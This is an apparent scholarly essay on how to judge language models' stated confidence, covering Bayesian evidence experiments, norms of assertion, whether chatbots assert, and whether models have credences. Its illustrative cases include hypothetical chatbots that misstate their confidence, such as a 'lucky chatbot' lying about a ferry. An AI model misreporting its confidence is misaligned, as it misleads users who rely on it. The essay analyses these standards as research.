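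Hofweber and colleagues do think that coherence norms apply to models trained to be truthful. These norms concern how credences held at the same time fit together, so we can check them without deciding what the evidence is. For example, the credences in a claim and in its negation should add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues assign a model a credence in a claim by asking it whether the claim is true, then dividing the probability of its affirmative answers by the combined probability of its affirmative and negative answers.

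They take their argument for the norm from the philosopher James Joyce, who proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth whatever the facts turn out to be. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that the ferry runs and 0.5 that it doesn't. The sum of its squared errors is 0.34 if the ferry runs and 0.74 if it doesn't. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the sums fall to 0.32 and 0.72. The argument assumes that the model aims at truth. A model trained only to continue text does not, and because its training text contradicts itself, perhaps it should produce contradictory predictions.

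The paper also suggests that a speaker whose "I am certain" doesn't match its credence is arguably breaking a coherence norm, which would make the belief-relative standard a coherence norm too. But coherence requires much less than the evidence-relative standard. The careless chatbot is coherent as long as its credence that the ferry doesn't run is 0.1.

### Does models' confidence follow the evidence?

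Researchers can test whether models follow the Bayesian rule even if it is unclear whether they should. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o, questions accompanied by different kinds of evidence. The questions came from collections of science questions, trivia and mathematical word problems. They measured confidence by asking the model for a number, by reading the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, and by sampling several answers.

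The researchers altered each question's supporting passage by replacing its sentences with conflicting ones, adding contradictory sentences to the original, removing about half the sentences, or swapping in the passage from another question. They also wrote "coincidental" explanations, which reach the right answer by a guess, a vague memory or faulty reasoning. Under the Bayesian rule, supporting evidence should raise confidence in a claim, contrary evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. For the science questions, the average stated confidence and the share of right answers were as follows.

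| Evidence supplied | GPT-3.5-turbo: confidence | GPT-3.5-turbo: share right | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Supporting | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Supporting, with contradictions added | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Conflicting | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Irrelevant | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Coincidental | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

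Supporting evidence raised confidence for both models, in every collection and by every measure. Adding contradictions to the supporting evidence made almost no difference. Conflicting evidence significantly lowered confidence only for GPT-4o, and only when the experimenters asked it for a number. Irrelevant passages should have had no effect, but they lowered stated confidence. Passages from a completely different field lowered it less than passages from the same field.

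In a separate test, Kim and colleagues varied the quality of evidence that contained the right answer, for instance by attributing it to a reputable source or to an anonymous online post. Better evidence raised the models' stated confidence and their confidence as measured by sampling, but not the word probabilities. It didn't always improve the answers. When the models stated their confidence as a number, they were right more often with the less reputable source.

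These averages are an imperfect test of the Bayesian rule, because the rule concerns confidence in one fixed claim, whereas the experiment recorded confidence in whichever answer the model gave. In the paper's illustration, a model reads that animal cells convert food into energy using chloroplasts, answers "chloroplasts", and reports a confidence of 0.8. Its credence in the right answer, mitochondria, may still have fallen as the rule requires. Both models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

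Some results look better or worse depending on the standard. With coincidental explanations, GPT-3.5-turbo got 97% of the trivia questions right but stated an average confidence of 0.82, about the same as with no evidence. It was underconfident by the world-relative standard. Kim and colleagues count the lack of change as a failure to detect that the evidence was unreliable. But a guess gives little support to an answer, so by the evidence-relative standard there was little reason for the model's confidence to rise.

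On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo was right only 2% of the time when given conflicting evidence, yet its average confidence was 0.93. That confidence may be reasonable if the model's evidence is a passage it has no reason to doubt, but it is much too high if the evidence includes whatever the model could have discovered by checking the reasoning. The model may not have been able to discover much, since it solved only 8% of the same problems without help.

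### Specifying and misjudging the evidence

An answer key settles whether a claim is true, but nothing comparable shows what a model's evidence supports. The 8% for the ferry depends on the assumed error rates of timetables and on the starting probability. If that were 50% instead of 90%, the same timetable would give 1%. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a similar problem in ethics. One can't say what a person ought to do given *only* that she made a promise, because the answer depends on other facts, such as whether she made it under duress. Kim and colleagues use a version of Bayesian theory in which the probability is conditional on background information as well as on the evidence, but somebody still has to decide what that background is.

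This objection is strongest when an evaluator wants an exact figure and weaker when they only have to identify clear failures, because 90% is far too high whether the timetable supports 8% or 1%. *Truthful AI* takes this second approach to questions that evaluators don't know how to settle, such as the effect of minimum wages on employment. It suggests treating overconfident claims as negligent and allowing any claim that is tentative enough.

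A model can also misjudge its evidence sincerely. Suppose a chatbot reads the timetable but mistakes the Saturday column for the Sunday one, and so believes at 0.9 that the ferry runs. By the evidence-relative standard, its honest "90%" is as bad as the lucky chatbot's lie. If *e* is the confidence that the evidence supports and *c* is the speaker's credence, then

$$|s - e| \le |s - c| + |c - e|$$

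The whole distance of 0.82 comes from misreporting, |*s* − *c*|, for the lucky chatbot and from misjudgement, |*c* − *e*|, for the chatbot that misread the column. An evaluator who knows only the statement and the evidence can't tell the two cases apart. The comparison in *Truthful AI* instead addresses whether the mistake was avoidable. If most other systems would have read the column correctly, the error is negligent even though sincere.

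The evidence-relative standard can even require an insincere report. If the chatbot is still 90% confident that the ferry runs but has learned to repeat whatever a document supports, it will say 8%. This matches the evidence but misstates the chatbot's credence by 82 percentage points. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey accepts some statements of this kind, because her norm for assertion requires that a claim be reasonable to believe, not that the speaker believe it. On the belief-relative standard, the 8% answer is a misreport. To satisfy both standards, the chatbot has to lower its credence to 8% before it answers, which takes the care in forming beliefs that Williams called Accuracy.

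## What entitles a speaker to state a level of confidence?

Lackey's view and the belief-relative standard differ on the chatbot's 8% because they set different requirements for making a statement. Philosophers call such a requirement a norm of assertion. To assert something is to put it forward as true, rather than to ask it, joke about it or say it on stage. A speaker can break the norm and still make an assertion, as liars do. Philosophers mostly discuss the norm for plain statements such as "It will rain", so this section starts with those and then turns to percentages.

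### Truth, knowledge, reasonable belief or belief

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on the philosophy of language for AI, gives two of the standard proposed rules for when a speaker may assert a claim. The truth rule requires that the claim be true, and the knowledge rule requires that the speaker know it. Two other proposed rules don't require truth. One requires that the claim be reasonable for the speaker to believe, and the other requires only that the speaker believe it.

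The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued for the knowledge rule in *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000). One argument is that people commonly answer an assertion with "How do you know?", which presupposes that the speaker knows. Another is that "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" (a Moorean sentence, after G. E. Moore) sounds absurd, although it could easily be true. If asserting something requires knowing it, the speaker admits in the second half of the sentence to having had no right to assert the first.

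His third argument concerns lotteries. Suppose Miriam holds one ticket in a fair lottery with 2,000 tickets. Her chance of losing is 0.9995, which is higher than the probability of most things people say without hesitation. Yet it seems improper for a speaker who knows only the odds to tell her flatly, before anyone has announced the result, that her ticket has lost. Williamson thinks this is because the speaker doesn't know that it has lost. A bigger lottery wouldn't help, so no probability short of certainty would be enough.

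Lackey argued in *Norms of Assertion* (2007) that the knowledge rule forbids some good assertions. In her best-known example, a devout schoolteacher believes in creationism on faith but recognises that the scientific evidence overwhelmingly supports evolution. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she can't know it, but Lackey thinks she does nothing wrong in asserting it, and calls this a selfless assertion. Lackey's norm requires that the claim be reasonable for the speaker to believe, and that the speaker assert it at least partly for that reason. Defenders of the knowledge rule reply that ordinary people who hear such stories tend to say that the teacher believes, and even knows, what she tells the class.

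In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) defend a much more permissive rule, that speakers should say what they believe, and argue that belief takes little confidence. If Miriam announces that she has entered the lottery instead of saving for retirement, a friend can reasonably tell her, "You're not going to win the lottery!" In a variant, Miriam is one of 1,500 colleagues with a ticket each, and Claire has bought the other 500 tickets. Someone asked who will win might answer "It'll be Claire" with a credence of only 0.25. Likewise, a host who has 98 acceptances for a party can say that 98 guests are coming, even though the probability that all of them come is only 37% if each has an independent 1% chance of staying away.

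The norms give different verdicts on these cases.

| Norm | "Miriam will lose" (credence 0.9995) | "Claire will win" (credence 0.25) | The teacher on evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Proper if Miriam loses | Proper if Claire wins | Proper |
| Knowledge | Improper | Improper | Improper |
| Reasonable belief | Depends on whether odds alone make belief reasonable | Improper, unless belief takes little confidence | Proper |
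| Belief, as Mandelkern and Dorst understand it | Proper | Proper as a best guess | Improper |

### How strong is a flat assertion?

In response to Williamson's arguments, Mandelkern and Dorst argue that "How do you know?" isn't always a fair reply. If someone says he doesn't know what a friend will bring for dinner and then, when pressed for his opinion, says "He'll get Indian", it would be bizarre to ask how he knows. By contrast, people can nearly always ask "Are you sure?" but hardly ever "Do you think that?", presumably because a person who asserts something is already expected to think it.

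The reply on Moorean sentences uses a game show. A contestant who has to guess when the Seven Years' War started can say that she doesn't know, and then say "The war started in 1760." She can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." The knowledge rule can't explain why the combined sentence is wrong, because the guess alone was acceptable even though she didn't know the answer. "He'll bring Indian, but I'm not absolutely certain" sounds just as bad. Explaining this in the same way would require a norm of absolute certainty, and hardly anyone could then say where they had parked their car.

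They tentatively suggest instead that a speaker must act as if absolutely certain while making the assertion, but may admit doubts before or afterwards. They concede that they don't know why such a rule would exist, but it fits what listeners conclude. Someone who hears Liam say that John will bring Indian food can report that Liam thinks so, but can't report from that remark alone that Liam is certain.

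This matters for grading chatbots because researchers often treat an unhedged answer as a claim of near-certainty. If a user asks for a best guess and the chatbot names a television station without hedging, it hasn't overstated its confidence under the weak norm. The stricter reading is more plausible when the user hasn't asked for a guess, as with a question about a drug dose. Mandelkern and Dorst accept that some situations call for a higher standard, and that a witness under oath shouldn't simply say what she thinks. The same unhedged wording can therefore convey different amounts of confidence, and a grader who ignores the question will misjudge some answers.

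But their lottery cases don't settle whether a speaker needs belief or reasonable belief, because the people in them are assumed to believe what their evidence supports. Lackey's example of the teacher separates belief from evidence. Mandelkern and Dorst have an example that counts against Lackey. If Catherine says that John will bring Indian and then denies thinking so, it sounds very strange for her to add that she stands by what she said. But it is less strange for the teacher to say that she stands by the lesson because it is what the evidence shows. A speaker who reports the state of the evidence seems to have a right to speak that Catherine lacks.

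### Two readings of "I am 70% sure"

When an uncertain speaker adds a hedge, it becomes less clear what she has asserted. Mandelkern and Dorst consider the sentence "The war—I'm just guessing here, I don't know—started in 1760." It could mean "My guess is that the war started in 1760", which is about the speaker. Or she could be making an assertion about the war and separately hedging it.

"I am 70% sure it will rain" can be read in the same two ways. It can be a report about the speaker's own mind, which is true if her credence is 0.7, whether or not it rains. It can also be a claim about the world, equivalent to "There is a 70% chance of rain", which is true if the chance is 70%, even if her credence is different. A single day can't show whether that chance was right, so the natural check is whether it rains on 70% of the days about which she says this. Under the truth rule, then, the belief-relative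 test, *s* = *c*, applies to the report about her mind, and the world-relative test applies to the claim about the weather.

Suppose a forecaster privately thinks rain is 50% likely, but her station's computer, which has an excellent record, gives 70%. If she says "There is a 70% chance of rain", then like the teacher, she asserts what the evidence supports without believing it. If she says "I am 70% sure", she overstates her confidence by 20 percentage points. The ferry chatbot could likewise say that the timetable makes the Sunday ferry about 8% likely, without claiming to be only 8% sure. A user would probably still assume that the chatbot believed this, so it might have to say more to avoid misleading her.

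The two readings also differ in what a speaker should withdraw when she learns that she was wrong. If the forecaster finds out that the computer had used last week's data, she should withdraw her claim about the chance of rain, but she needn't withdraw a statement that she was 70% sure if she really was.

People rarely separate the two readings in everyday conversation. Mandelkern and Dorst point out that "What do you think will happen in the race?" is a normal way to ask about the race, and "Joe will win" is a normal answer. The same words don't answer "What does Mark think will happen?", so the reply is about the race and isn't a shortened report of someone's opinion. Similarly, a user who asks a chatbot how sure it is that the ferry runs on Sunday usually wants to know whether to go to the harbour. If she then found a timetable with no Sunday service, the chatbot would be evasive if it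 replied that it had only been describing its own state. When a speaker answers a factual question with "I am 70% sure", listeners can normally judge the figure both by whether it matches the speaker's belief and by whether it matches the facts.

Most of a chatbot's factual answers concern matters that are already settled. If a chatbot says it is 70% confident that a particular station first showed a Canadian series, the number can't describe a physical chance, because the station either did or didn't. On the worldly reading, which takes stated confidence to be about the facts rather than the chatbot's beliefs, the number must mean something else, such as how strongly the evidence supports the answer or how often answers of this kind are right.

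The other complication is that a speaker can be mistaken about her own mind. The belief norm, applied to a report about oneself, requires her to believe that her credence is 0.7. If it is actually 0.5, she satisfies the norm and yet has a report-credence gap of 0.2. Her statement is sincere but inaccurate, and its subject happens to be herself. The knowledge rule would require her to know her own credence, which for a language model would mean having reliable access to its internal confidence. (Whether a model has any credence to be right or wrong about is a separate question.)

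### Can a 70% belief be knowledge?

Someone who is 70% sure of rain doesn't know that it will rain, so the knowledge rule seems to let her assert only something about the odds or about herself. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a probabilistic belief can itself be knowledge, just as a full belief can. On this view, someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain may know that rain is 70% likely. This knowledge needn't be about her own mind or consist in a full belief about physical chances.

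Under this view and Williamson's rule together, a speaker must meet strict conditions to state a confidence of 0.7. She must have that credence, because one can't know what one doesn't believe, and she must have good grounds for it. The blurring reporter is perfectly calibrated but fails the first condition, because it says 60% while believing 90% or 30%. The mistaken reporter fails because its 90% doesn't fit the facts. The careless ferry chatbot might be honest and calibrated, but its 90% isn't knowledge because it ignored the timetable.

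Knowledge also excludes getting the right number by luck. Suppose a chatbot takes its chance of rain from a weather page that has always been reliable. Unknown to anyone, the page froze a week ago and has shown 70% ever since. Today the forecasters' real figure also happens to be 70%. The chatbot believes the number, had good reason to trust the page and agrees with the best forecast available. But it would have said 70% on any day that week, so it doesn't know that rain is 70% likely. This is a probabilistic version of reading the correct time from a stopped clock. Neither the report-credence gap nor a check against the day's best forecast would expose the problem, but checking the whole week's forecasts might.

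Moss applies her view to courts. Bare statistics about a group can make a defendant's guilt very probable, but they seem too weak to convict on. She thinks a juror who has only the group's rate may not have ruled out that this defendant is an exception, and so may not have the knowledge a verdict requires. A similar worry applies to a chatbot that states its average accuracy on a type of question. For example, GPT-3's training could attach a low-confidence label to "10 × 10 = 100". The average behind the label was accurate, but anyone who had considered that particular calculation would have seen that it was an exception.

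Knowledge normally requires truth, but it is less clear what makes "rain is 70% likely" true. If such a claim were true only when it matched a physical chance, nobody could know that a settled trivia answer was 70% likely to be right. If calling the claim true only meant agreeing with it, an overseer would have nothing to measure. In practice, Moss's view is more useful for explaining what is wrong with a stated probability than for scoring it.

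### Do chatbots assert anything?

All of these norms apply to speakers who make assertions, and whether chatbots do is disputed. Bernard Williams, whose notion of Sincerity corresponds to the belief-relative standard, doubted in 1973 that machines make assertions. He wrote that the concept of assertion is tied to "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". A system that can't make that decision can be neither sincere nor insincere.

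In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) set two requirements for a system to make assertions. Its outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they serve to convey how things are. The agents it interacts with must also be able to sanction it, since assertion is a social practice with norms that people enforce. A language model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement, because its outputs need only be likely continuations. Further training for correctness, or for staying close to supplied documents, may give the outputs a descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that even these models fail the second requirement.

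As Williams and Bayne (2024) explain the argument in *Chatting with Bots*, a speaker can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of its credibility, it is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. People do keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on human ratings arguably makes it sensitive to their judgments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot. They imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough complaints, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its record, but nobody would say that the complaints punish it or that it asserts the temperature.

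The thermometer example is a problem for the idea that calibration training could make a chatbot answerable for its percentages. Training that lowers a model's score when it is overconfident changes what it says later, just as the button changes the thermometer. Whether this training is also a sanction depends on whether the model has interests, which Butlin and Viebahn suggest would probably require it to be conscious or to care about something.

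Williams and Bayne face a dilemma over whether chatbots assert. There are serious reasons to think they do. Chatbots are useful because they are often informative, and they defend, explain and retract what they have said. People also distinguish a false statement in a chatbot's factual answer from one in a story it was asked to write, and only the first worries them as a "hallucination". But there are also serious objections. Besides the problem of sanctions, chatbots may not understand their words, may lack beliefs and intentions, and may be unable to keep track of what their listeners think. Any position on the question must either answer these objections or explain why chatbots seem to assert when they don't.

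One way to count a chatbot's answers as assertions is to loosen the definition of assertion. According to Williams and Bayne, *Making AI Intelligible* suggests that theories of assertion are modelled too closely on people, and that a more abstract theory would include machines. They reply that someone would first have to produce that theory and show that it was better. Another way is to treat the chatbot as a proxy, like a child whose father sends her to buy flour. But in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, no one obviously plays the father's role, because nobody composed or approved the particular answer.

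Williams and Bayne propose that assertion comes in degrees. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something like asserting that she went to the zoo, though she only partly grasps words, minds and norms. They call this proto-assertion and think that chatbots do it too, with a different mix of abilities. They cite studies in which researchers found activity inside models that tracks whether a statement is true, and changed the models' true-or-false answers by altering that activity. They say that a self-calibrating thermometer doesn't make proto-assertions, because it can't explain or defend its readings.

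Calling chatbots "proto-asserters" is a reasonable way to describe an in-between case, though it leaves unclear which norms apply to them. Adults correct a toddler who says "zoo!" when she went to the park, but they don't usually accuse her of lying. If chatbots are proto-asserters too, it may be fair to expect accuracy from them before sincerity.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If so, a chatbot that produces "I am 70% sure" hasn't stated any level of confidence, and the reader has read one into the words, as she might read a message into marks that ants had left in the sand.

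### If chatbots only seem to assert

The world-relative standard applies even if this conclusion is right. A thermometer doesn't assert the temperature, but it can still be badly calibrated and mislead the people who rely on it. Researchers can likewise count how often a chatbot is right when it says "70%", and ask readers what probability its wording conveys, without deciding whether the chatbot meant anything by it.

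The belief-relative standard survives in a weaker form, as a way to diagnose faults. If a fuel gauge disagrees with the sensor in the tank, a mechanic knows to repair the gauge and leave the sensor alone. Comparing a chatbot's stated confidence with its internal confidence can likewise reveal a fault in how it reports confidence. A gap between the two would no longer support an accusation of insincerity, because it would not show that the chatbot itself had broken an obligation.

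In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that users engage in a kind of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who speaks. He thinks the conversation is still worth having because people can learn from it, and he connects the study of chatbots with that of scientific instruments. Williams and Bayne object that his view leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. This may not matter much for checking confidence, because within the pretence a user still needs to know whether the character's "70%" is a good guide to the facts.

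The obligations could pass to people. A company that puts a chatbot on its website and stands behind the answers can lose customers or face a court, so it can be sanctioned in the way Butlin and Viebahn require. They take seriously the use of AI to make assertions on a person's behalf. The company can adopt "I am 70% sure" as a claim about the ferry and answer for it. But if the sentence reports a state of mind, it is unclear whose it would be, since probably nobody at the company has any opinion about that ferry. The rule against negligent falsehoods in *Truthful AI* works well here because it depends on what the system could feasibly have recognised, not on why it spoke.

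### Which norm do people apply to AI speakers?

Philosophers' intuitions about these cases conflict, so some researchers have asked ordinary people. Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, used a story about Bob, who has good reasons to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but is wrong in one version of the story. In the first study, the 495 participants didn't think the claim had to be true for Bob to assert it. A second study compared justified and unjustified beliefs. In all three countries, people's answers fitted a norm of justified belief. This norm is closest to the evidence-relative standard, but unlike Lackey's norm, it also requires the speaker to believe the claim.

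The result is contested. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, a defence of the knowledge rule, says that experiments Kneer published in 2018 contained a confound, and that follow-up studies without it again found that people require truth. It describes the evidence for the knowledge rule as "far beyond reasonable doubt", which is hard to reconcile with the three-country results. People's answers to such stories probably depend a good deal on how the experimenter words the question.

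Comparable results for AI speakers don't seem to have been published yet, but a European project led by Kneer is working on them. HERA's *NIHAI*, a summary of the project by a network of humanities research funders, lists several experiments that compare norms of assertion for chatbots and human conversation partners, with the papers still in preparation. The project runs until 2028, according to the University of Zurich's *Norms of Assertion in Linguistic Human-AI Interaction*. An obvious experiment would be to put a chatbot in Bob's place and test whether people still forgive a false but well-supported claim. A version with percentages would also be needed, because the story about Bob concerns a plain statement.

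A 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff, which HERA reports, gives some reason to expect a difference, because people in it judged humans and AI systems by different moral standards. In hard trade-offs, participants were more likely to say that an AI should choose the fair option than that a human should, even when that option did less good overall. But the study was about choices, and people who want an AI to be fairer than a person may not also want it to be more cautious in what it asserts.

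*Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, by Yuan, Allott and Kissine, describes an experiment on a related question, whether people change their minds as readily for an AI as for a person. Participants judge general-knowledge statements true or false and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. They then see conflicting answers from an AI and a human and choose which to agree with. One group is told that the AI is more accurate, another that the human is, and a third is told nothing about accuracy. If people care only about reliability, the labels "AI" and "human" should make no difference once they know which is more accurate. The conference abstract reports a completed first round with 100 people to select the statements, but no results from the main experiment, planned with 180. Those results will show whom people believe, but not what they think a speaker is entitled to say.

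## Do language models have degrees of belief?

The belief-relative standard compares what a speaker says with what the speaker believes. If a chatbot says it is 80% sure that the Sunday ferry runs, but nothing in it amounts to a belief about the ferry, then the report-credence gap is undefined because there is no credence to compare with the 80%.

Researchers often attribute credences to language models without asking whether models can have them. Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that researchers who say a model is 70% confident mean it literally. They find it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. They add that even if models have credences, the usual measurements may not track them, so published attributions could be generally false.

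### What researchers mean

When researchers attribute confidence to language models, they seem to be describing the models. They also support these claims with experiments, which suggests they think there is a fact to discover. Keeling and Street also rule out two other readings of the claims.

A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, but when researchers say "the model is 95% confident", they often mean confident in a claim such as "David Fincher directed *Fight Club*", which isn't about what word comes next. A useful number extracted from the model would be enough to warn users about doubtful answers, whether or not the model believes anything. But these researchers typically say they want honest models, which seems to require that the model have beliefs to report. Lin and colleagues' worry about a model imitating a calibrated person, for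 instance, only makes sense if the model has its own confidence, which the imitation could misrepresent.

This argument is about what researchers mean, and they could still be wrong. Eighteenth-century chemists were also speaking literally when they said that burning wood released phlogiston, a substance that does not exist.

### The case for real credences

Keeling and Street use "credences" to mean mental states of the same kind that people have, which help to cause behaviour. A computer program could have such states only if a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. They grant this for the sake of argument and ask what evidence there is that language models have credences.

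A model's statements about its own confidence don't show that it has degrees of belief, or credences, because a system that has learned to mimic human writing will talk about being sure whether or not it is. A better argument is that credences might be the best explanation of what models can do. For instance, a model can move around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has more and less confident beliefs about where things are. But it might instead rely on statistical patterns in language, and the ability alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

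Probes provide more direct evidence, because they can use a model's activations to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. However, Keeling and Street point out that the state a probe detects need not be a belief. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true claims, a probe could predict truth from those desires. Even a belief-like state might only mark claims as true or false, without any degree in between.

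*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment that bears on whether language models have degrees of belief. Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on symbols produced by a process with hidden states. Predicting the next symbol well requires tracking how probable each hidden state is. The networks' activations encoded those probabilities in an orderly geometric pattern, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe as, in effect, the networks' credences. The experiment shows that training on prediction can produce graded internal states, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has such a state about an everyday matter like a ferry.

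Some sceptics think such experiments are irrelevant because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how the system achieves that goal. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and they came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Likewise, keeping track of what is true may help a model predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call the sceptics' inference the "redescription fallacy", and add that chatbots go through further training for other purposes.

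### Why measurements may miss a credence

Keeling and Street's third claim concerns three common methods: asking a model how confident it is, asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, and reading the probabilities it gives to words such as "Yes".

A model's stated number is an unreliable guide because the model chooses its words by a weighted lottery. If it says 75%, it might have said 60% on another run. Counting many answers averages out the luck, but the count depends on settings that the user controls. One of these, the temperature *T*, determines how strongly the lottery favours likely words. If *x<sub>k</sub>* is the score the model gives to word *k*, the probability of choosing that word is

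$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

If a model can answer only "Yes" or "No" and answers "Yes" 70% of the time at a temperature of 1, it would answer "Yes" 84% of the time at 0.5 and 60% of the time at 2. Changing the temperature presumably doesn't change the model's credence. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from all words, including unlikely ones. This removes the distortion, but they still see no established reason why the spread of answers should reveal a credence.

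Another problem is that credences are about claims, while word probabilities are about words. Suppose that, when asked whether the ferry runs, a model gives 55% to "Yes", 10% to "Absolutely", 15% to "No", 12% to "Probably" and 8% to irrelevant words. Counting only "Yes" gives a credence of 0.55 but arbitrarily ignores "Absolutely". Adding the two gives 0.65, but then the figures for "yes" and "no" add up to only 0.8. Dividing by that total, as Hofweber and colleagues do, gives 0.81. This ignores "Probably", which is also an answer, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of saying "Probably" with a 65% chance of saying yes.

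These objections are strongest against treating any one number as the model's exact credence. A noisy measurement could still be informative, just as a kitchen scale that is off by a few grams still measures weight. The missing explanation is a more serious problem, because the three methods could agree closely without measuring belief if they all responded mainly to how familiar a phrase is.

### What counts as a belief?

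Theories differ on whether to look for beliefs inside a system, in its behaviour, or in how well attributing beliefs to it explains that behaviour.

On representational theories, a credence of 0.9 that the ferry runs is an internal state that stands for that claim, has a certain strength and influences behaviour in the right way. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representing the world: their activations carry information about it, affect what the models do, support reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection through training.

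Millière and Buckner's main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its activations could identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. When researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board. Later studies, which they also discuss, suggest that the model relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than one consistent picture of the game. Beliefs built from such rules might guide behaviour well even if they were inconsistent with one another.

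On dispositional theories, a credence is a readiness to act, which economists traditionally measure with bets. Herrmann and Levinstein describe paying a person $1 − (1 − *x*)² if a claim is true and $1 − *x*² if it is false, where *x* is the probability she states. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects to earn 79 cents by saying 70% and only 75 cents by saying 90%, so she does best by stating her actual credence. This doesn't work on a chatbot, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Developers could use a similar rule to reward answers in training, but that would change the model and might change the credence they wanted to measure.

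Researchers can also observe a model's choices without offering it money. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of options described by graded attributes. The choices followed a systematic pattern, but the models' reports of which attribute had mattered most only partly matched what drove the choices. This is some evidence that models have stable dispositions, and weaker evidence that they can report them.

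Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain sufficiently complex behaviour. On this view, we have to attribute beliefs and desires together. Suppose an AI agent says it is 99% sure that a file is unused, but spends an hour checking before deleting it. It may be less sure than it says, or it may be very sure and also very averse to mistakes. Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, points out that odd enough beliefs and preferences could rationalise any behaviour. We therefore need a standard for what a rational agent would believe in the circumstances, although people never fully meet such standards either.

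Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to use beliefs and desires to describe a coding agent that makes a plan, tests its code and revises the plan when a test fails. But they note that users set its goals, that it usually starts each session with no memory, and that training and instructions may push its behaviour in different directions. They conclude that it is still an open question whether language models' dispositions to act are stable enough.

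Some behavioural definitions of belief are too narrow for assessing honesty. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses one close to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's, on which a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. If we extended this to confidence, a model that always said it was 90% confident in a claim would have a credence of 0.9 by definition, and consistent misreporting would be impossible. To allow for dishonesty, a theory has to identify credence by something other than the report, such as internal states or other behaviour.

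Herrmann and Levinstein favour looking for beliefs in a model's internal states because they think its behaviour provides too little evidence. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for finding beliefs inside a model are too fragile and need grounding in behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein's reason was stronger in 2024, when they could write that language models did no long-term planning. Agents that work through many steps now offer much more behaviour to interpret.

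### Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for deciding whether an internal state is a belief, and a state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** requires the state to track the truth on matters where the model ought to know it. If the state comes in degrees, it should do well on a measure such as the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but reasonableness is harder to test, and true beliefs explain a model's success better than merely reasonable ones.

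A probe can be accurate without detecting truth, because other properties go along with truth. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that accurately separated true statements from false ones, but their examples included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that coincided with truth only in the original examples.

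**Coherence** requires the state to obey the rules of logic or probability, at least approximately, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. A method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" must also work for combinations of them, such as the two claims joined by "and". But states that aren't beliefs can be coherent too. *Beyond Calibration: Do a Typed-Decision Model's Probabilities Obey the Probability Axioms?* (2026) gives the example of a system choosing among three labels that always assigns 1/3 to a label and 2/3 to its negation. Its answers pass every coherence test in the paper but contain no information about the question.

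**Uniformity** requires the same way of reading the model's state to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Without it, researchers couldn't extend a method from questions with known answers to the questions where they most want to know what the model believes. An early study by Marks and Tegmark found that a model could encode truth differently for positive and negated statements, even when both were about cities. A model might track the truth piecemeal. Herrmann and Levinstein would then say that it has beliefs in some sense but no single representation of them.

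**Use** requires the model to rely on the state when producing its output. Researchers can test this by editing the state so that it represents a true claim, such as "umbrellas keep people dry", as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for the rain, the state was probably functioning as a belief.

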